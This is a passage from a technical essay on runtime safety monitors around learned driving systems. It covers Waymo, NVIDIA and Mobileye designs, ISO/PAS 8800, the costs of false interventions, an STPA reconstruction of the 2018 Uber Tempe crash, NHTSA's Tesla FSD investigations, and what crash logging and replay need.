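Waymo promotes its monitor in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), which describes an independent layer on the car that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. The article gives no figures to support this, and it points out that the standards Waymo recommends would also favour the company's head start.

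Waymo's layer is itself based on AI, so an analyst would need to ask which of its checks follow readable rules. It is also worth asking how independent the layer is of the foundation model. In its December 2025 description of that model, Waymo wrote that one component generates the car's trajectories and also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, a vehicle that the model misses could be missing from both the plan and the check. It is unclear from either account whether the layer relies on them.

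NVIDIA takes a more traditional approach in Halos, its vehicle safety system. Halos surrounds the AI model with rule-based functions designed to stay within defined bounds, and has its own perception. An analyst could examine these rules with a table like the one for the RTA system. Mobileye limits the role of end-to-end control further. According to Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, its network can output control commands directly, but the company treats that output as one redundant component with a fairly high failure rate.

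Companies that rely more heavily on end-to-end models describe their protections in more general terms. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, calls its end-to-end system fully interpretable and mentions several layers of redundancy in hardware and software. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says a developer can't just add data and hope hallucinations go away. Kendall wants an architecture that remains end-to-end but is also "functionally safe". These aims are reasonable, but an analyst would need to know which component can override the network, and what feedback it uses, before adding it to a diagram of the system.

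The main international document on the subject is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) applies to safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses unsafe behaviour of the vehicle that results from:

- *output insufficiencies*, such as a network that misses a lorry in spray although nothing has broken;
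- *systematic errors*, such as a mistake over units in the software;
- *random hardware errors*, such as a memory fault that changes one of the network's weights.

Developers have to consider the whole vehicle's behaviour, which suits an analyst who sets requirements outside the network. An ISO document describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. But it does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so the analyst still has to work out which unsafe control actions a monitor should prevent.

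Some developers already use ISO/PAS 8800. The inspection company TÜV Rheinland assessed NVIDIA's safety planning against it and two older standards. The planning was for a Level 4 system, which is meant to drive without supervision in set conditions. The assessment covered how NVIDIA plans to manage and test safety, so it is useful evidence about the company's process, but it does not show how often a monitor would miss a lorry.

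### False interventions and other costs

*SafetyNet* (2021) added a rule-based fallback to a learned planner. In simulation, the fallback reduced collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but passive behaviour rose by 29.5% because the car drove more cautiously. This trade-off is worthwhile if the car sometimes waits too long at a junction, but less so if it stops in a motorway lane.

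A monitor that checks often will raise false alarms even if each check is very reliable. At 20 checks a second, it makes 72,000 an hour. If one check in a million wrongly detects an unsafe gap, the car will brake for no reason about once every 14 hours of driving. Requiring three bad readings in a row would remove most brief errors, but it would delay every real intervention by 0.1 seconds, or 2 metres at 20 metres per second. It would not help with an error that persists, such as a bridge that the radar keeps detecting as an obstacle or the false touchdown signal on the Mars Polar Lander.

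The engineer also has to decide how much error in the feedback to tolerate. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes the trade-off. A controller that tolerates large errors must drive more cautiously all the time, while one that tolerates only small errors will switch to its fallback more often. In the distance check, allowing for an error of 5 metres requires a gap of 45.4 metres. Allowing for only 1 metre reduces the gap to 41.4 metres, but the car must then use the fallback whenever the error might exceed 1 metre.

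Checks also take computing time. TaxiNet ran 33 times a second by itself, but only 25 times a second with its detector and fallback. If a monitor delays braking, the response time in the distance formula has to include the delay.

The braking itself can be dangerous. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that the required responses may reduce comfort and fuel efficiency, but an STPA analyst would worry more that the car behind will hit the braking car. Under RSS, the rear driver is normally responsible for that collision. STPA counts the injury as a loss whoever is to blame, so a monitor can follow RSS correctly and still send an unsafe control action.

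The analyst should therefore fill in the usual table for the monitor as well as for the network. For the braking car, it might begin:

| Unsafe control action by the monitor | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Does not command braking when the true gap is 35 m and the safe distance is 40.4 m | Measure the gap with a sensor that the network does not use |
| Commands hard braking on a clear road with another car close behind | Set a maximum rate of false interventions and count them on the road |
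| Commands braking too late for the brakes to act within 0.5 s of the gap becoming unsafe | Limit the total delay from sensor to brakes |
| Stops braking while the gap is still unsafe | Continue until the gap exceeds the safe distance by a set margin |

Hobbs and colleagues likewise require the RTA system to act only when necessary. They leave the acceptable rates of false alarms and missed detections for the design stage. A threshold that catches more real dangers usually produces more false alarms, and a crew that has had several needless interventions may be tempted to turn the system off.

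A monitor that intervenes correctly must still hand control back, and *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that the logic for transferring control between redundant systems adds complexity and can itself fail. Suppose the monitor brakes when the gap falls to 40.3 metres and returns control at 40.5. If the network then accelerates because it still overestimates the gap, the monitor will soon brake again, and the car may repeatedly speed up and slow down, confusing the driver. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs, which keep control until the situation meets a set condition. A latched monitor could hold the car back until the gap reached 50 metres, but the network would close the gap again unless the monitor also limited the car's speed or asked the driver to take over.

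## Explaining a crash from the records

Some cars will crash however carefully engineers set requirements around the network. To explain a crash, an analyst needs records that show whether the feedback, the process model, the control algorithm or the control path was at fault. Investigators had such records for a fatal 2018 crash of a car with a modular stack, but the public files on Tesla's Full Self-Driving contain much less.

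### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. Uber's software logged how it classified each object and where it expected the object to go, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses that log to reconstruct the last seconds:

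| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Standing still after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
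| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. It usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

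A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 4.2 metres in three seconds, about the width of a lane on that road. The woman's earlier positions would have shown that she was crossing, but the software kept discarding them. Even when a classification lasted long enough to build up a history, the software still predicted that she would move along the left lane, because it had classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

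The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

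If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the software applied it. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

An analyst can place each of these events under an STPA heading:

- *Feedback* to the software was adequate. Radar and lidar had both detected the woman more than five seconds before impact, and the system reported no sensor failures.
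- The *process model* was wrong, because the software discarded her earlier positions and assumed the wrong goals.
- The *control algorithm* delayed braking for a second and then ruled out hard braking.
- The *control path* was sound, as far as anyone could tell. Investigators found no defects in the brakes.

An analyst who had only the video from the system's forward camera might easily have got the first of these wrong and blamed the sensors, because the woman becomes visible in that video only about two seconds before impact.

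The log also makes it possible to estimate how much each flaw mattered. At 1.2 seconds the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had started braking at once, within Uber's limits, it would still have reached that point at roughly 30 to 35 miles per hour, because the braking could only build up slowly. Uber later raised the limit on how fast braking could build up from 5 to 20. With that limit and no delay, the speed would have been a little over 20 miles per hour. But under the original limits the car could have stopped completely if the software had predicted the collision about 2.2 seconds before impact. An engineer who could fix only one thing should therefore have started with the predictions. (These estimates assume that the brakes follow each command immediately.)

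Even this log, which records that the lidar classification switched between "vehicle" and "other", does not record what in the lidar data made it switch.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It did not name the software as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

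In the control structure, the operator is a controller above the software. Phone records showed she was streaming a television programme. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the driving system's status, but the tablet's log recorded no interaction at that time. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car slowly along the road could see a colleague dressed like the pedestrian from 194 metres away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

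The software also did not alert the operator when it detected an emergency and began holding back the brakes, even though Uber had made her the main safeguard in such situations.

Uber was also a controller, and a camera facing the driver's seat gave it feedback about its operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used such recordings to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. But managers checked the recordings infrequently, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the recordings of this operator. In autumn 2017, Uber also stopped putting a second person in each car.

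Volvo's own emergency braking was another missing safeguard. It was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Uber had disabled a runtime monitor that had its own sensors, and had not replaced all of its functions. These organisational causes could occur just as easily with an end-to-end network.

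### Two open investigations of Tesla

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has two broad investigations of Full Self-Driving (FSD), one into crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust, and the other into traffic violations.

| | Reduced visibility | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024, upgraded March 2026 | October 2025 |
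| Vehicles covered | 3.2 million | 2.9 million |
| Incidents | Nine crashes, one of them fatal | 58 incidents at opening, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured |
| Alleged behaviour | FSD does not detect that its cameras see poorly, or warns the driver too late | FSD runs red lights, enters opposing lanes or uses the wrong lane at junctions |
| Last known deadline for crash data | 23 September 2026 | 17 April 2026 |

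The visibility investigation is now an engineering analysis, a stage that typically precedes a potential recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) alleges a defect in FSD's "degradation detection system", which is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. This system works much like a runtime monitor, but the public file doesn't show how separate it is from the driving network.

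In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD either did not detect the conditions impairing its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. An analyst can treat the glare or dust as a cause of faulty feedback from the cameras, and the missing or late warning as unsafe behaviour by the monitor. NHTSA also reports that Tesla's answers included other crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

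NHTSA's summary does not identify the record behind that last finding, which sounds like a flaw in the process model. If the record is a list of detected vehicles that FSD produces for the display, the network may not have used that list to drive. The fatal crash may also have involved older software, because it happened in November 2023, before the switch to end-to-end city driving that Fortune dated to 2024.

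NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes six crashes in which a Tesla entered a junction against a red light. In at least some incidents, the car appeared to stop completely and then set off again. The network might have mistaken another lane's green light for its own or followed a neighbouring car, and these faults would need different repairs. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, so a tester could return there and vary the conditions. Tesla has since acted to address the problem at that junction, so the test would need the earlier version of the software.

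By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports that might relate to the violations. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asks Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must include how FSD classified signals and lane markings, whether those classifications were correct, what FSD planned to do, what it displayed and what the driver did.

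These nearly match the columns of the Tempe table. A modular stack's interfaces provide the data for those columns. With an end-to-end network, Tesla may be able to supply a signal state that the network output but not show that the planned movement depended on it.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests about reduced visibility (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency asked for the software version in each crash, vehicle logs, video and pictures of the planned path. It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the data used to train and test the degradation detector, and how often the detector was right. It did not specifically ask for the driving network's weights or internal activations.

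Much of this material has arrived slowly. In February, Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had received a second extension to submit video and vehicle logs in the violations investigation. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) then allowed Tesla to send written narratives for incidents where the agreed data were not available. In the visibility investigation, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight requests, including the crash data, to late September. As of early December 2026, the regulator appears not to have closed either investigation or ordered a recall.

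None of these documents identifies a cause inside the driving network or uses the term "end-to-end", so they provide no evidence that the architecture caused the crashes. The two cases are also not a fair comparison of architectures, because NTSB had finished studying a single crash with a comprehensive data set from Uber, while NHTSA is still looking for a defect across millions of cars. NHTSA may also know more than it has published, since Tesla can ask it to keep commercially sensitive answers confidential.

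Outsiders may learn little even about fatal crashes. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report that redactions in federal records raise questions about what the public can learn. But investigators can establish some important facts without access to the network. In one fatal crash, they found that the driver had overridden FSD (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). As with the openpilot crashes, an analyst should first determine who or what was controlling the car.

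### What to record before a crash

An analyst can't examine records that the car never stored, so the logging requirements belong in the original hazard analysis. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had kept it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

| Record | Why the analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data exactly as the network received them, with times | To separate bad feedback from unsafe controller behaviour, and to run the network again |
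| Route, speed, driver requests and the network's memory | To find causes outside the current image |
| Versions of the weights, other software, camera calibration and map | To run the same controller that was in the car |
| Every output, and whether it controls the car | To compare what the network planned, displayed and commanded |
| Some internal activations | To use probes and to check that a replay is accurate |
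| The monitor's inputs, decisions and alerts | To explain why it did not intervene |
| Commands received by the steering and brakes, and the car's motion | To find faults in the control path |
| The driver's gaze, steering and pedal use | To explain what the driver did |

At least one record of the car's motion should come from a separate system. In Tempe, investigators checked Uber's data against Volvo's own modules and found that the two were consistent.

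The sensor data take up the most space. Eight cameras with a million pixels each, two bytes per pixel and 20 images a second produce 320 megabytes a second. A car could keep the last 30 seconds, or 9.6 gigabytes, in a continuously overwritten buffer and save the contents after a crash, hard braking or a takeover. It should also save some ordinary moments, so the analyst can check whether an apparent cause is just as common when nothing goes wrong.

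Compressed video needs far less space, but compression changes the pixels slightly, and a network that was close to braking may act differently on the altered images. NHTSA has asked whether Tesla's "direct photon count" update, which Tesla said removes the effects of glare, would have helped in each crash. If the update uses camera data that the older software discarded before recording, nobody can answer that question by replaying the stored video.

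The car doesn't have to store every activation, because investigators can calculate them later from the exact inputs, the weights, the network's memory at the start and any random numbers it used. A few stored activations are enough to check the calculation. The developer must also keep every released version of the weights.

### Replaying a moment

Suppose the car with the braking network hits a lorry in road spray. The records show that it was 40 metres behind the lorry and closing at 15 metres per second when the network commanded no braking. The engineer first replays that moment without changing anything. If the network brakes in the replay, some input, version or timing in the replay is wrong, and the engineer has to find the error before going further.

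If the replay matches the log, the engineer can change one thing at a time:

1. Remove the spray from the current image and from the earlier images in the network's memory. If the network brakes, the spray probably contributed. As a control, the engineer should also edit an irrelevant part of the images.
2. Restore the spray and cancel an old lane-change request. If the network brakes, the request contributed.
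3. Restore the request and alter the activations so that a tested probe reads the true gap. If the network brakes, it had probably misjudged the gap.

The first two runs can identify inputs that contributed to the crash. The third may be needed to tell whether the cause was a wrong estimate of the gap or a bad braking rule, and it has the same limits as any intervention on activations.

A simple replay is reliable only for the first changed decision. If the network brakes at 5 metres per second squared in the replay, the true gap after two seconds would be 20 metres, but the recorded images would still show the lorry 10 metres away and closing fast. Any later command would respond to a situation that the network's own braking would have prevented.

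To go further, the engineer needs a simulator that generates new images as the car moves, and must assume how other people would respond. Volvo ran simulations of the Tempe crash to find out what its disabled emergency braking might have done, using 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to get out of its path, and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The 20 variations need not be equally likely, so the result can't be read as an 85% chance of saving her. The simulation also assumed ideal sensors and a woman who walked in a straight line at constant speed. In the video she looks towards the car about a second before impact, and a real person might then have stopped or run.

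Uber ran another simulation with its software from September 2018. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Since the crash, Uber had changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and no longer delay emergency braking. The simulation therefore supports the changes as a whole but doesn't show how much each one helped. Uber could have tested this by making one change at a time to the software from the night of the crash.

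Such replays may reveal several changes that would each have prevented the crash. In Tempe, better path prediction, Volvo's emergency braking or an attentive operator might have been enough. Replays cannot establish which of these was *the* cause, but an STPA analyst does not have to choose one and can write a loss scenario and a requirement for each.
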